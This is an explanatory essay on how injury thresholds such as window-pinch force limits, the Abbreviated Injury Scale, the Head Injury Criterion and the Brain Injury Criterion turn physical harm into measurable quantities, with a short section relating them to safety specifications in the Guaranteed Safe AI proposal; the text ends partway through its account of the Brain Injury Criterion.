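# Injury thresholds in cars and robots as a model for defining harm in measurable terms

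## How an injury threshold turns harm into a number

Injury biomechanics is the study of how mechanical loads (blows, squeezes, sudden accelerations) damage the human body. Researchers at Wayne State University began experiments on skull fracture in 1939, and engineers and regulators now use the field to decide how hard a machine may hit or press someone. US rules set limits on the loads that a crash test dummy, a mechanical model of a human body of a set size fitted with sensors, may experience in a test crash. Standards for collaborative robot applications, in which people share the robot's workspace and sometimes touch it, set similar limits on contact force.

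In each case, an agency or committee has replaced the word "harm" with a measurable quantity. This interests some AI safety researchers, who want to prove mathematically that an AI system will not hurt people and so need a definition of "hurt" they can use in a proof. People have already written such definitions for cars and robots and argued over them.

Every injury threshold depends on six things: a mechanism by which tissue gets injured; a physical quantity that seems to drive that mechanism; an instrument that measures the quantity; a sample of bodies in which someone has observed injuries; an injury risk curve, which gives the probability of an injury of at least a stated severity at each value of the quantity; and a limit that somebody chooses.

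### A finger in a car window

A car window closing on a finger is about the simplest example of an injury mechanism. The glass compresses the finger against the frame, flattening the soft tissue, and if the glass keeps moving, the bone or joint deforms and may break. Some mechanisms are harder to see. Albert King, in the opening chapter of Yoganandan, Nahum and Melvin's *Accidental Injury* (2015), gives the example of head restraints on car seats. Carmakers fitted them to prevent whiplash, the neck pain that follows a rear-end collision, but whiplash did not go away.

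The physical quantity for the finger is force, in newtons. A hundred newtons is roughly the weight of a 10 kg bag. Distance would also have been a reasonable choice, since a gap too narrow for a finger injures it, and distance still enters the measurement through the instrument.

Both the US and UN rules for windows that reverse automatically have the tester put a cylindrical rod in the opening, close the window on it, and check that the glass reverses before the force exceeds 100 N. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, compared the two procedures in a proposal in the Federal Register (2009). The rods range from 4 mm across, about the size of a small child's finger, to 200 mm, the width of a large man's head. The US test uses stiffer finger-sized rods, at 65 N per millimetre of compression, so the force reaches 100 N after the glass has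 travelled about 1.5 mm. The UN figure is 10 N per millimetre, which lets the glass travel 10 mm before reaching the same force. At a typical closing speed of 100 mm per second, the window has 0.015 seconds to react in the US test and 0.1 seconds in the UN test.

So two rules with the same limit of 100 N can give a finger quite different protection. NHTSA rejected the softer rod in 1993 because a child's finger in a 10 mm opening could be severely injured while the glass travelled those 10 mm.

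Two studies tested human tissue, though neither sample closely resembles a six-year-old's hand. *Einklemmung eines Kinderfingers* (2012) ("Jamming a Child's Finger") describes a test on a single extra little finger that surgeons had removed two days earlier from an eight-month-old girl. The researchers squeezed it at five positions while watching the bones by X-ray. On average, the bone or joint began to deform at 78.4 N, which is below the legal limit, and they proposed a new limit no higher than 50 N. *Finger injuries caused by power-operated windows of motor vehicles* reports on cadaver hands, some from donors aged 80 or over. The researchers found bruise-like marks, superficial skin damage and unstable joints at 300 N, and open crush injuries and fractures at 500 N.

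Neither experiment yields a risk curve. A single finger gives one data point, and two force levels show only roughly where injury begins. To draw a curve, researchers load many specimens to different levels, record which ones are injured, and fit a statistical model that estimates the probability of injury at each level. The field prefers curves because people vary so much, by age, sex and other factors, that King considers absolute tolerance values "not very meaningful".

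A risk curve can also show that an established value is well above the point at which injury begins. In *Experimental and numerical replication of blunt ballistic impact on a male thorax*, researchers recreated shootings from French and American police reports on an artificial chest and a computer model of it, to link physical measurements to the recorded injuries. At an indentation of 44 mm, a standard value in body armour testing, they estimated a risk of about 45% for rib fracture and about 52% for lung injury.

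Someone still has to decide where to set the limit. Womack (1995), writing to Volkswagen as NHTSA's acting chief counsel, explained that the agency applied the 100 N requirement to windows that can close unsupervised, because a child could get caught. It exempted the last 4 mm of travel, where it saw no possibility of injury and expected ice or misalignment to trigger needless reversals. By 2009 no manufacturer had certified a vehicle to this requirement. They all used another option in the standard, which ties the window to the ignition key. NHTSA suspected that its demanding finger test had discouraged manufacturers from installing slightly weaker reversing systems that could have saved children from strangulation, and it asked for comments on switching to the UN version. It also knew of no significant injury from any of the reversing windows already on US roads. This is some evidence that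 the less strict test is adequate, though the agency had no windows certified to the stricter test for comparison. NHTSA withdrew the proposal in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Power-Operated Window, Partition, and Roof Panel Systems* (2011).

Other officials have set different limits for much the same harm. For powered doors, which also mostly hurt fingers and hands, *Crushing forces of power operated doors* (2015), from the German accident insurers (DGUV), gives a limit of 150 N for the static force but none for the dynamic force of the moving door, which can be considerably greater.

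The finger example shows why four terms should be kept distinct. A threshold is the level of a measured quantity at which pain or injury begins in a given person or tissue, so 78.4 N is the threshold for one kind of damage to one infant's finger. A limit is the maximum value a rule allows, here 100 N. Regulators choose limits, and they can set one above the threshold that researchers have measured for some people. An injury criterion is a formula that turns physical measurements into one number meant to track injury. For a finger it is just the peak force, whereas the Head Injury Criterion condenses the head's acceleration over time into a single score. The injury risk curve relates the criterion to the probability of injury, so a regulator can use it to see how many injuries a proposed limit would allow, which is rarely zero. King writes that for a vehicle to be affordable, its design should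 result in injuries between moderate and serious.

### The Abbreviated Injury Scale

"Moderate" and "serious" are technical terms here. A risk curve needs a fixed meaning for the injury whose probability it gives, and in car safety that meaning nearly always comes from the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS). The Association for the Advancement of Automotive Medicine (AAAM) maintains the scale. It first appeared in 1969, and the latest of its eight revisions and updates dates from 2015, according to AAAM's *AIS FAQ's*. The scale ranks single injuries from 1 to 6. The encyclopedia article *Abbreviated Injury Scale* illustrates the levels with these examples:

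| AIS level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor | Superficial cut |
| 2 | Moderate | Fractured breastbone |
| 3 | Serious | Open fracture of the upper arm bone |
| 4 | Severe | Perforated windpipe |
| 5 | Critical | Ruptured liver with loss of tissue |
| 6 | Maximal | Complete severing of the aorta |

"AIS 3+" means an injury of level 3 or worse. Level 6 is reserved for a short list of specific injuries that medicine cannot currently treat. A patient's death does not raise the level, so a fatal level 4 injury is still coded as 4. Coders enter a 9 when they know too little to rank an injury, such as a "crush injury to the head" with no further detail. When a person has several injuries, researchers often report only the highest level, called the maximum AIS or MAIS.

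AIS levels are ranks, so a level 4 injury is worse than a level 2 injury but not necessarily twice as bad, and the step from 1 to 2 need not equal the step from 4 to 5. People do arithmetic on the ranks anyway. The Injury Severity Score, a common summary for patients with several injuries, adds the squares of the AIS levels of the worst injuries in different body regions. In a worked example from UBC Wiki's *Injury Criteria, Scaling, and Databases*, injuries of levels 5, 3 and 3 give 25 + 9 + 9 = 43, so one critical injury counts for nearly three serious ones. The ranking alone cannot justify that weighting, which would need separate evidence, such as how often patients with each score die.

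Experts assign the ranks by consensus and give heavy weight to threat to life, so the results can look odd to patients. NHTSA's window proposal in the Federal Register estimated that 1,726 finger injuries of level 1, 196 of level 2 and 21 of level 3 occur each year. These figures are probably too low, since they relied mainly on emergency-room records and many people with a pinched finger never go to hospital. The three levels cover bruises, broken bones and severed fingers. A severed finger therefore ranks below a perforated windpipe, even though the windpipe may heal completely.

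UBC Wiki's *Injury Criteria* describes whiplash as a long-term injury that rates only AIS 1, and puts its cost in the United States above 19 billion dollars a year. A risk curve for AIS 3+ neck injuries leaves out whiplash and its cost. AAAM has tried to fix part of this problem. Its *About AIS* explains that the 2008 update of the 2005 edition completely restructured the codes for arms, legs and pelvis, because injuries there so often cause lasting impairment without killing anyone. The scale still gives each injury a single number, which does not measure pain or time off work.

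### Where the evidence comes from

Researchers cannot ethically break a volunteer's bones, and most of the difficulties with the evidence follow from that. Volunteer tests stop when they cause pain, a point King calls the "ouch" level, and the volunteer may then leave the programme. There have been exceptions, such as the US Air Force colonel John Stapp, who rode a rocket sled at up to 1,000 km/h. *Development and Validation of Dummies and Human Models Used in Crash Test* credits his runs with tolerance data that became widely used in the field. But volunteer tests normally involve low speeds and light loads. They can show the load at which pain begins and how a living, tensed body moves, but not the load at which a bone breaks.

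Researchers get fracture data from cadavers, whose muscles have no tension and whose tissue degrades. *Additive Manufacturing of Head Surrogates for Evaluation of Protection in Sports* notes that tissue outside a living body behaves differently however fresh researchers try to keep it. The donors may also differ in age and sex from the people the limit should protect. Cadavers cannot report pain, lose consciousness or develop a disability over the following year, so the data leave out these kinds of harm.

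Living animals are useful for studying concussion and other injuries of function, and researchers have struck the heads of monkeys and dogs for this purpose. They then have to convert the results to humans. A monkey's head differs from a person's in shape as well as size, and no scaling rule removes the doubt this creates about the converted results.

Dummies are the last step, a way to repeat the same measurement on many cars. They cannot be injured, so a force reading from a dummy's neck has no medical meaning until someone has linked it to injuries in cadavers, animals or real crashes. Dummies also rest on an engineering assumption. According to UBC Wiki, a structure's mechanical response depends only on its geometry, its materials and the loads on it, so a good enough copy will respond as a body would. The copies are imperfect. The Hybrid III, the dummy that carmakers use everywhere,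 is generally stiffer than a human and has a less flexible torso, which King attributes to the difficulty of building a device that is both lifelike and repeatable.

Computer models of the body are fast and inexpensive, and they can estimate quantities that sensors can't measure, such as the strain deep inside the brain. According to King, most researchers still trust experiments more, and the *Stapp Car Crash Journal*, a leading outlet in the field, publishes only models validated against experimental data. Those data come from the same volunteers, cadavers and animals. A model can interpolate between tests, but where nobody has tested a child's body, there is little data to check the model against.

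### World models, specifications and verifiers

Some AI researchers would use numbers like these more strictly, as part of a quantitative guarantee of safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AI systems that come with such a guarantee, based on three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable proof that the system satisfies the specification if the world behaves as the world model describes. Where a full proof is out of reach, the verifier may instead give an upper bound on the probability of a violation.

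Suppose the system is the software that closes a car window. The world model would contain the position and speed of the glass, the force of the motor and the stiffness of whatever is in the way. The specification could require the squeezing force to stay below 100 N. The verifier would have to show that, for every obstruction the model allows, the software reverses the glass before the force reaches 100 N.

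The specification can use only variables that the world model contains. This model includes force but not fingers, so the specification cannot yet include the rule "do not injure a finger". Someone must first have studied mechanisms, bodies and risk curves, and chosen 100 N on that basis. The proof covers only the force, so it would be the same for a baby whose finger starts to deform at 78.4 N. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that for a chatbot that gives advice, even the variables are hard to name, because whether the advice does harm can depend on many kinds of facts about the person who follows it.

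## The Head Injury Criterion

The effect of a blow to the head depends on both the peak acceleration and how long the acceleration lasts, so a peak value alone, though enough for a finger, is not enough for the head. The Head Injury Criterion (HIC) accounts for both. *A New Biomechanical Assessment of Mild Traumatic Brain Injury Part 2*, by Newman, Barr and colleagues, reports that HIC was the most widely referenced measure of its kind by 2000. US rules for frontal crashes first set the HIC limit at 1,000 and later at 700, calculated over a shorter time interval.

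The formula goes back to a curve that researchers at Wayne State University drew around 1960, with rather little data behind it.

### The Wayne State Tolerance Curve

E. S. Gurdjian and J. E. Webster were studying head injury in dogs at Wayne State by 1943, according to UBC Wiki's *Brain neck injury criteria*. In 1954 Ford commissioned the university to find out how hard a forehead can strike a steel block. As Fenner, Thomas and colleagues recount in *Final Report of Workshop on Criteria for Head Injury and Helmet Standards* (2005), the researchers dropped detached cadaver heads and whole embalmed bodies. The tests showed which combinations of acceleration and duration broke the skull.

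The researchers were studying concussion, but a cadaver cannot lose consciousness, so they took a skull fracture as the sign that a living person would have had a concussion. Kleinberger, Sun and colleagues (1998) explain this in *Development of Improved Injury Criteria*, where they review head injury data for NHTSA. H. R. Lissner presented the first version of the curve in 1960. Gurdjian published the final form in 1963, after the group had added results from animals, volunteers and clinical research.

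The Wayne State Tolerance Curve relates the acceleration of the head to the time for which a person can tolerate it. It slopes downward, since a head can take a very high acceleration for a millisecond or two but only a much lower one for longer. Different stretches of the line rest on different evidence:

| Stretch of the curve | Subjects | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest pulses | Embalmed human cadavers | The skull fractured |
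| Intermediate pulses | Animals | The animal was concussed |
| Longest pulses | Living volunteers on sleds | No apparent injury |

The line therefore marks blows that broke bone at its short end and rides from which people walked away at its long end, so no single probability of injury applies to all of it. The true threshold at the long end lies somewhere above the line, but the experiments could not show how far above.

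Inferring concussion from skull fracture is also unreliable. Mahajan (1974), in *Standards for Athletic Helmets*, surveyed the literature for the US Consumer Product Safety Commission and accepted that a fracture generally indicates a severe impact. But a blow whose force spreads over the skull can fatally damage the brain without breaking the bone. Helmets and padding spread force this way, so fracture is least reliable as a sign of brain injury in impacts with the surfaces that safety engineers design. The inference can also fail in the other direction, because a simple crack in the skull does not threaten life unless the brain is also hurt.

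### Gadd's Severity Index

To use the curve, a tester must describe a blow by one acceleration and one duration, but a head's acceleration in a real crash rises, dips and may spike again when the head hits something else. Engineers could score such a pulse by its peak, which ignores duration, or by the area under it, which equals the change in velocity but ignores how abruptly the change came. Gadd (1966), in *Use of a Weighted-Impulse Criterion for Estimating Injury Hazard*, warned that laboratory tests without a suitable weighting could rank competing designs in the wrong order of safety.

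Charles Gadd, who worked at General Motors, took his weighting from the Wayne State curve. With acceleration $a$ on the horizontal axis and duration $T$ on the vertical axis, and both axes logarithmic, the curve is close to a straight line with a slope of −2.5:

$$\log T = \log K - 2.5 \log a$$

Rearranging gives $a^{2.5}\,T = K$. Every point on the line has the same value of $K$, so $K$ can serve as the threshold between tolerable and dangerous blows. Gadd set it at 1,000 because, according to *Fundamentals of Impact Biomechanics* (King, 2000), that figure matched some of the Wayne State data. With acceleration in multiples of gravity (g) and time in seconds, a steady 251 g for 1 millisecond (ms) scores 1,000, as do 100 g for 10 ms and about 40 g for 100 ms.

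For a pulse that changes from moment to moment, Gadd raised the acceleration to the power 2.5 at every instant and added up the results:

$$SI = \int_0^T a(t)^{2.5}\,dt$$

This is the Gadd Severity Index, and a score above 1,000 indicated danger to life. The exponent makes intensity count for much more than time, so an instant at 100 g contributes 5.7 times as much as one at 50 g. Gadd also drew on data from longer pulses, including sled tests on primates. Kleinberger and colleagues found that the index fitted both these data and the fracture data well for durations up to 100 ms.

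### Versace's correction and the HIC formula

John Versace, of Ford's Automotive Safety Research Office, accepted the curve as a starting point but rejected Gadd's derivation. *A Review of the Severity Index* (1971) calls the formula "unsupportable", because the same logic could justify a wide range of exponents, including infinity. Versace thought Gadd had conflated a formula fitted to the tolerance data, a scale of severity, and a measure of the strength of an uneven pulse, which Versace called its "effective acceleration".

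A little algebra shows how this can happen. To get one effective acceleration for an uneven pulse, raise the acceleration to some power $m$ at each instant, average over the pulse, and take the $m$th root:

$$a_m = \left[\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T a(t)^m\,dt\right]^{1/m}$$

The score of the pulse is then $a_m^{2.5}\,T$. If the acceleration is constant, $a_m$ equals that constant for every $m$, so every choice of $m$ fits the Wayne State line equally well. With $m = 2.5$, the score is Gadd's index. With $m = 1$, $a_m$ is the ordinary average acceleration, and as $m$ goes to infinity, $a_m$ approaches the peak.

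For uneven pulses, the choice of how to summarize acceleration matters a great deal. If a head undergoes 100 g for 5 ms and then 20 g for another 5 ms, the ordinary average gives a score of 279, Gadd's index gives 509, and the peak gives 1,000. Depending on the method, the same blow is either well within tolerance or right at the danger line, and the curve can't be used to determine which is correct.

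Versace settled it by going back to what the curve described. The Wayne State group had developed it for average accelerations, so any pulse compared with it should also be represented by its average. NHTSA modified this version to agree better with the long-duration volunteer tests, and in 1972 it proposed the result as a replacement for the Severity Index in its frontal crash standard:

$$HIC = \max_{t_1,\,t_2}\left\{\left[\frac{1}{t_2-t_1}\int_{t_1}^{t_2} a(t)\,dt\right]^{2.5}(t_2-t_1)\right\}$$

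Here $a(t)$ is the size of the straight-line acceleration at the head's centre of gravity, in g, and $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the start and end of a window within the pulse. A program averages the acceleration over a window, raises the average to the power 2.5 and multiplies by the window's length in seconds. It repeats this for every possible window, and the highest result is the score.

The search is needed because an average can hide a dangerous spike. In the example above, the whole 10 ms averages only 60 g and scores 279, while the first 5 ms averages 100 g and scores 500. No other window scores higher, so the HIC is 500, and the mild second half of the pulse does not lower it.

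Long pulses cause the opposite problem. A steady 40 g for 100 ms scores 1,012 if the window may cover all of it, although the acceleration is never especially high. In 1986 NHTSA limited the window to 36 ms, which reduces the score for the same pulse to 364. The current US version allows only 15 ms, which reduces it to 152. A HIC value therefore means little without the maximum window, so engineers write HIC36 or HIC15 to specify it.

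The units are also odd. If $a$ is a pure number (a multiple of gravity), the score is in seconds, so a HIC of 1,000 is strictly "1,000 seconds". Mahajan notes that writers almost always leave the unit out.

### Two ways to stop a head

Suppose a head moving at 8.8 metres per second (about 32 km/h) hits part of a car's interior and stops. In the first car, the surface gives way and slows the head at a constant 60 g, which takes 15 ms. In the second car, a stiffer surface slows it at a constant 120 g, which produces the same change in velocity in 7.5 ms.

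For a constant pulse the worst window is the whole pulse, provided it fits within the maximum, so the arithmetic is short:

| | Softer surface | Stiffer surface |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | 60 g | 120 g |
| Duration | 15 ms | 7.5 ms |
| Stopping distance | 6.6 cm | 3.3 cm |
| Calculation | 60^2.5 × 0.015 | 120^2.5 × 0.0075 |
| HIC | about 418 | about 1,183 |

The stiffer surface scores 2.8 times as high and exceeds a limit of 1,000, while the softer one stays well below it. A measure based on the area under the pulse would have rated the two cars as equal. For a given change in velocity, HIC rises with the acceleration to the power 1.5, so doubling the stopping distance cuts the score by nearly two thirds. Here, that takes an extra 3.3 cm of material that crushes evenly.

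### Disputes over the data and the exponent

King, who worked at Wayne State, concedes that its researchers plotted the curve from "very few data points" and with questionable instruments. According to *Helmet Standards*, Voigt Hodgson, also of Wayne State, said in 1989 that he was not confident the university's data on pressure inside the skull supported the published conclusions, though he stood by the research behind a separate limit of 400 g. This is a recollection of a conversation, so it is weak evidence by itself, but it agrees with the published criticism. Mahajan had already concluded in 1974 that the available thresholds for head injury were either questionable or missing.

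Defenders of the curve could point to later experiments in which a Japanese group led by Ono struck the heads of monkeys and other non-human primates. King takes the results to confirm that the curve is valid. They answer the complaint about sparse data better than the complaint about fracture, because a living primate can be concussed. The results must still be converted from a monkey's head to a person's, which remains a problem.

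*Testing the Validity and Limitations of the Severity Index* reports scores for nine cadavers whose skulls had all fractured in impact tests. The scores ranged from 540 to 1,760, with a median of 910. They cluster around 1,000, which gives some support to Gadd's choice, but at least five of the nine skulls fractured below that supposed danger line. Because every skull fractured, the experiment cannot show how many would have survived the same scores. In the study's helmet tests, the index agreed well with the Wayne State curve, as expected, since the index was derived from that curve.

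Like Gadd's formula, several rival formulas relied on the acceleration-time tolerance curve and so inherit any errors in it. The damage index in *Evaluation of Impact Test Accelerations* (1970) fitted the curve better than Gadd's formula did, and its supporters argued that it described the mechanism of damage more directly. The Effective Displacement Index treats the head as a mass on a damped spring and scores a blow by how far the mass moves. Its developers adjusted the spring's frequency and damping until the model reproduced the curve. A better fit would be an advantage if the curve were known to be right.

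James Newman made a more basic objection in *Head Injury Criteria in Automotive Crash Testing* (1980). He argued that the whole concept of HIC is invalid because no general relationship exists between the motion of the head and the injury inside it. If he was right, more data or a corrected exponent would not help, because two blows with the same acceleration record could injure the brain differently. Versace, who had seen part of this problem, recommended the averaged formula for the time being but thought a measure should eventually reflect the probable degree of brain injury.

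By 2005 Newman was more willing to grant HIC some merits. At the helmet workshop that Fenner and colleagues describe, he said that it correlates with injury better than peak acceleration does, because it takes some account of time, and that researchers had by then worked out risk curves for it. He and a fellow speaker, Narayan Yoganandan, also went through its faults:

- It covers only straight-line acceleration, while current thinking links most head injuries to rotation.
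- Its data come from frontal blows. Another participant, James McElhaney, cited studies of monkeys and humans in which the side of the head tolerated about half as much as the front.
- It takes no account of the type of injury or of mass.
- It can find an "unsafe" pulse inside a "safe" one, by discarding everything outside the chosen window.

The last fault comes from the search for the worst window. The search catches spikes that an average would hide, but it leaves out the rest of the blow. If two bursts of acceleration are separated by a long gap, the score may reflect only the worse one, and nobody had shown that a brain responds that way.

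The participants generally agreed that standards for crash helmets should not use HIC, though some already did. The UN standard for motorcycle helmets allowed a score of 2,400, and a newer standard for racing drivers allowed 3,500. Andrew Mellor, who presented the racing standard, said that its designers had included HIC to account for the duration of an impact, but had no empirical evidence that a limit of 3,500 would reduce injuries or deaths. Some helmets that met the rival standard of the Snell Memorial Foundation, a helmet-testing body, failed the UN limit on HIC, although Snell considered them protective. Helmets built for the UN standard failed Snell's tests, which use harder impacts.

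HIC remained in use for cars partly because nothing better was available. In 1978, a report from the National Bureau of Standards still called the Wayne State curve the most widely accepted summary of what was known about tolerance to concussion, although critics had already discussed its shortcomings rigorously. When NHTSA reviewed the alternatives in 1998, it judged computer models of the brain promising but too immature for a regulation. King adds that finding a better criterion would take more animal research, which ethical concerns restrict.

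### What the score predicts

HIC is best at predicting skull fracture, an injury its developers could observe in cadavers. *Head Injury Risk Assessment for Forehead Impacts* (Mertz, Prasad and Nusholtz, 1996) compares HIC with peak acceleration on an enlarged set of cadaver data and prefers the 15 ms version of HIC for assessing skull fracture risk, because it depends on time. *Predicting Mild Traumatic Brain Injury with Injury Risk Functions* (Young, 2013) also concludes that HIC accurately predicts fractures and other severe head injuries.

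The HIC is accurate for groups of heads, but individual skulls vary widely. Kleinberger and colleagues describe 54 cadaver impacts that combined drops onto rigid and padded surfaces, sled tests against windshields, and drops with helmets on. The lowest score at which a skull broke was 450, and the highest at which one stayed whole was 2,351. A score of 1,000 is well inside that overlap and corresponds to a fracture risk of a little under one half. The HIC windows in these tests lasted between 0.9 and 10.1 ms, so the data cover only short, hard blows and give little guidance about a score that accumulates over 36 ms.

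The evidence for brain injury is weaker. Researchers produced a separate risk curve for it, but their methods had several limitations, and the curve was nearly identical to the one for skull fracture. The Wayne State group had used fracture as a stand-in for concussion, and decades later the best evidence for the score based on their work still concerned fracture.

Newman and colleagues studied concussion in living people by using helmeted dummy heads to restage 12 collisions between professional American football players. They worked out the speed and angle of each impact from game video. Doctors had diagnosed concussion in 9 of the 24 players. The highest HIC in any restaged impact was 554, far below the limit of 1,000 then in force for cars. The researchers estimated that a player had a 50% chance of concussion at a HIC of about 240. One player was concussed at 130, while another had no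 diagnosis at 187.

These estimates are rough because there were only 24 players, and some without a diagnosis may have had a concussion that nobody examined. Peak acceleration also fitted the diagnoses slightly better than HIC did, so the sample does not support the idea that HIC is the better measure for milder injuries. But the gap between 240 and 1,000 is too large to be explained by the small sample, and a car could pass a limit of 1,000 while exposing its occupants to a high risk of concussion. Most of the concussed players had been hit on the side of the head, a direction that the original forehead drops had not covered, and the researchers thought that rotation of the head, which HIC does not measure, had probably played a significant part.

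## Brain injury from head rotation

HIC depends only on the straight-line acceleration of the head's centre of gravity, so a head that spins about that point has a HIC of zero, however fast it turns. The spin can still injure the brain, because brain tissue lags behind the turning skull and shears, with neighbouring layers sliding past one another.

A head attached to a neck rarely rotates without also moving in some direction, so the HIC in a real crash is rarely zero, but it can be low when the rotation is dangerous. Mueller (2025), in *New crash test metric can help address more types of brain injuries*, describes such a case from tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers largely fund. The dummy's head hits the airbag, which keeps it away from hard surfaces, and then whips to one side.

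In *Development of Brain Injury Criteria (BrIC)*, Takhounts, Craig and colleagues (2013) tested how closely HIC tracks brain strain. The team, mostly from NHTSA, struck the heads of seven kinds of dummy in 190 laboratory tests and fed the recorded motions into a computer model of the brain. Across all the tests, HIC accounted for only 8% of the variation in how much of the brain underwent heavy strain. When the team compared only blows to a single dummy with the same location, angle and padding, HIC accounted for about 90% of the variation or more in most groups.

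So HIC works well for ranking blows of one kind, since a harder blow raises both the acceleration and the rotation, but poorly for comparing blows of different kinds. For straight blows to the nose with a HIC of 1,000, the researchers' fitted lines imply heavy strain in about 25% of the brain with padding on the head and about 1% without it. Padding lowers the HIC of a given blow, so the impactor presumably had to strike the padded head much harder to reach the same score.

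Brain injuries also remained common among the people HIC-type measures were meant to protect. Takhounts and colleagues estimated that belted US car occupants suffered about 6,500 brain injuries rated AIS 3+ a year in frontal and side crashes between 1997 and 2011, and the risk in newer cars was, if anything, rising. Similarly, helmets built to existing standards have essentially eliminated skull fractures in helmeted sports, yet Americans still suffer as many as 3.8 million sports concussions a year, according to *Brain Injury Prediction* (Rowson and Duma, 2013).

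### Why rotation shears the brain

A. H. S. Holbourn explained the mechanism in the *Lancet* in 1943, using gelatine models. The brain strongly resists changes in volume but hardly resists changes in shape. Kleiven (2013), in *Why Most Traumatic Brain Injuries are Not Caused by Linear Acceleration*, puts the bulk modulus of brain tissue (its resistance to compression) at roughly 100,000 to 1,000,000 times its shear modulus (its resistance to shearing).

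A straight push on the head presses the brain against one side of the skull and pulls it away from the other. The pressure inside changes, but the brain deforms very little because the skull is closed and almost rigid. When the head rotates, the skull drags the outer brain along while the deeper tissue lags behind, and the tissue in between shears. This shearing requires no change in volume, so the closed skull doesn't prevent it.

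Kleiven simulated two impacts at the same speed into the same padding, one straight through the head's centre of gravity and the other at 45 degrees. The angled impact strained the brain substantially more. According to Kleiven, injury statistics show that angled impacts are also the most common in accidents.

Holbourn expected injury to be most likely in the parts of the brain that shear the most. *Noninvasive mapping of shear strain predicts the anatomical distribution* (2026) reports a test of this in people with mild brain injuries. The researchers used a form of magnetic resonance imaging to map which regions normally shear most, then looked for lost nerve-fibre tissue. In patients scanned some time after the injury, the regions that shear most had lost the most tissue. The researchers could not detect this pattern in patients scanned within 72 hours. The damage may take longer than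 72 hours to show on these scans, but the early results alone do not support Holbourn's prediction.

A blow can also injure the brain in ways other than shear. *When Physics Meets Biology*, a 2015 review, describes how the skull can bend inwards and bruise the tissue beneath it, and how the brain can strike the far side of the skull as the head stops. According to the review, rotation is highly injurious, but the exact mechanism is unclear. In one of the two leading theories, the shearing happens mainly at boundaries between tissues of different density, because those tissues move at different rates.

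### Evidence from primates and football players

In 1971 Ayub Ommaya and A. E. Hirsch quantified Holbourn's argument by publishing tolerances for concussion based on head impacts and whiplash in primates. Newman and colleagues list the resulting limits on rotational acceleration, below which a head should escape injury. The limit is 4,500 rad/s² if the head's rotational velocity changes by less than 30 radians per second (rad/s), or just under five full turns per second. For larger changes in velocity, the limit is 1,700 rad/s².

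Thomas Gennarelli worked with Ommaya on a 1972 comparison of rotational and straight-line acceleration. In 1978, Gennarelli and other colleagues rotated the heads of rhesus monkeys in the nodding direction and recorded how often concussion occurred and how severe it was. A 1982 study by Gennarelli's group examined coma in primates and diffuse axonal injury, which is widespread damage to the long fibres that connect nerve cells. Takhounts and colleagues reviewed this work and report that most of the animal studies concluded that rotating the head can deform these fibres enough to stop them working properly.

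The human values are much less certain. In 1985 Ommaya scaled the primate results to humans by brain mass, using the rule that a brain eight times as heavy tolerates a quarter of the rotational acceleration. This gave a human concussion threshold of 1,800 rad/s², with a rotational velocity of 20 to 30 rad/s. Ommaya called the information "reliable for the Rhesus, sketchy for the chimpanzee, and completely speculative for man".

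Straight-line acceleration may also help predict brain injury. It creates a brief difference in pressure across the brain, and Rowson and Duma note that animal experiments have caused brain injury with straight-line acceleration alone and with rotation alone. They analysed 63,011 head impacts recorded by sensors in football helmets, 37 of which had led to a diagnosed concussion. When a concussive impact was compared with a harmless one, the concussive impact had the higher peak straight-line acceleration about 98% of the time and the higher peak rotational acceleration about 96% of the time, a small but statistically significant difference. A formula that combined the two measures did no better than straight-line acceleration alone.

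This result is weaker evidence against rotation than it looks. Rowson and Duma assumed that nine in ten concussions go unreported, so they reclassified 207 of the hardest apparently harmless impacts as concussions. That makes any measure of a blow's hardness look more accurate. Takhounts and colleagues explain that the commercial helmet sensors measured only straight-line acceleration and estimated rotation from an assumed pivot point in the neck. Errors in that estimate would make rotation look less predictive. In a separate set of 58 impacts restaged with dummies, Rowson and Duma found no significant difference between the measures.

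The 24 player impacts that Newman and colleagues restaged do not clearly support either side. Peak rotational acceleration was the worst of six predictors of concussion. The best was Head Impact Power, the researchers' own measure, which is based on how fast the head's energy changes in both straight-line and rotational motion. With so few players, the ranking could easily change. Hard blows in football also tend to produce high acceleration of both kinds, so their effects are difficult to separate without animal experiments.

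### How Takhounts and colleagues built BrIC

NHTSA's researchers wanted a score for rotation that they could calculate from a dummy's sensors. They had little data on injured human brains, so they began with 67 earlier experiments on rhesus monkeys, baboons and miniature pigs.

They first converted each animal's head motion to human scale. For a human head λ times as large as the animal's, they divided the rotational velocity by λ and multiplied the duration by λ. If λ is 2, an animal's head turning at 100 rad/s for 10 milliseconds (ms) corresponds to a human head turning at 50 rad/s for 20 ms.

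The researchers then applied the converted motions to two finite-element models of the human head, which divide the head into many thousands of small blocks and compute how each one deforms. The two models gave very similar results, so they used only the smaller one, NHTSA's SIMon, for the remaining work.

Two measures summarized the strain. The cumulative strain damage measure (CSDM) is the share of the brain's volume in which strain exceeds a set level, here 25%. The maximum principal strain (MPS) is the greatest stretch found in the brain. Both separated severely injured animals from the others fairly well but far from perfectly. In a random pairing of a severely injured animal with one that was not, the severely injured animal had the higher CSDM about 83% of the time and the higher MPS about 78% of the time.

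To draw a risk curve, the researchers also had to match each animal injury to a human one. They treated severe injuries in animals, such as more than 15 minutes of unconsciousness, as equivalent to AIS 4+ in people, a level at which unconsciousness lasts more than six hours. No human data confirm this assumption. If it holds, the risk of an AIS 4+ brain injury reaches 50% at a CSDM of 0.49 or an MPS of 0.89.

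The models take hours to run, so the researchers looked for a simpler measurement that would track the strain. Peak rotational velocity did so best in the laboratory tests, while peak rotational acceleration had no relation at all to CSDM. The brain model also reached the same strain at different velocities depending on the direction of the turn. The Brain Injury Criterion (BrIC) therefore compares the velocity about each axis with its own critical value:

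$$BrIC = \sqrt{\left(\frac{\omega_x}{66.25}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\omega_y}{56.45}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\omega_z}{42.87}\right)^2}$$

Each $\omega$ is the highest rotational velocity about that axis, in rad/s, at any time during the crash.

| Axis | Movement of the head | Critical velocity | Turns per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | Tilting an ear towards the shoulder | 66.25 rad/s | 10.5 |
| y | Nodding | 56.45 rad/s | 9.0 |
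| z | Turning from side to side | 42.87 rad/s | 6.8 |

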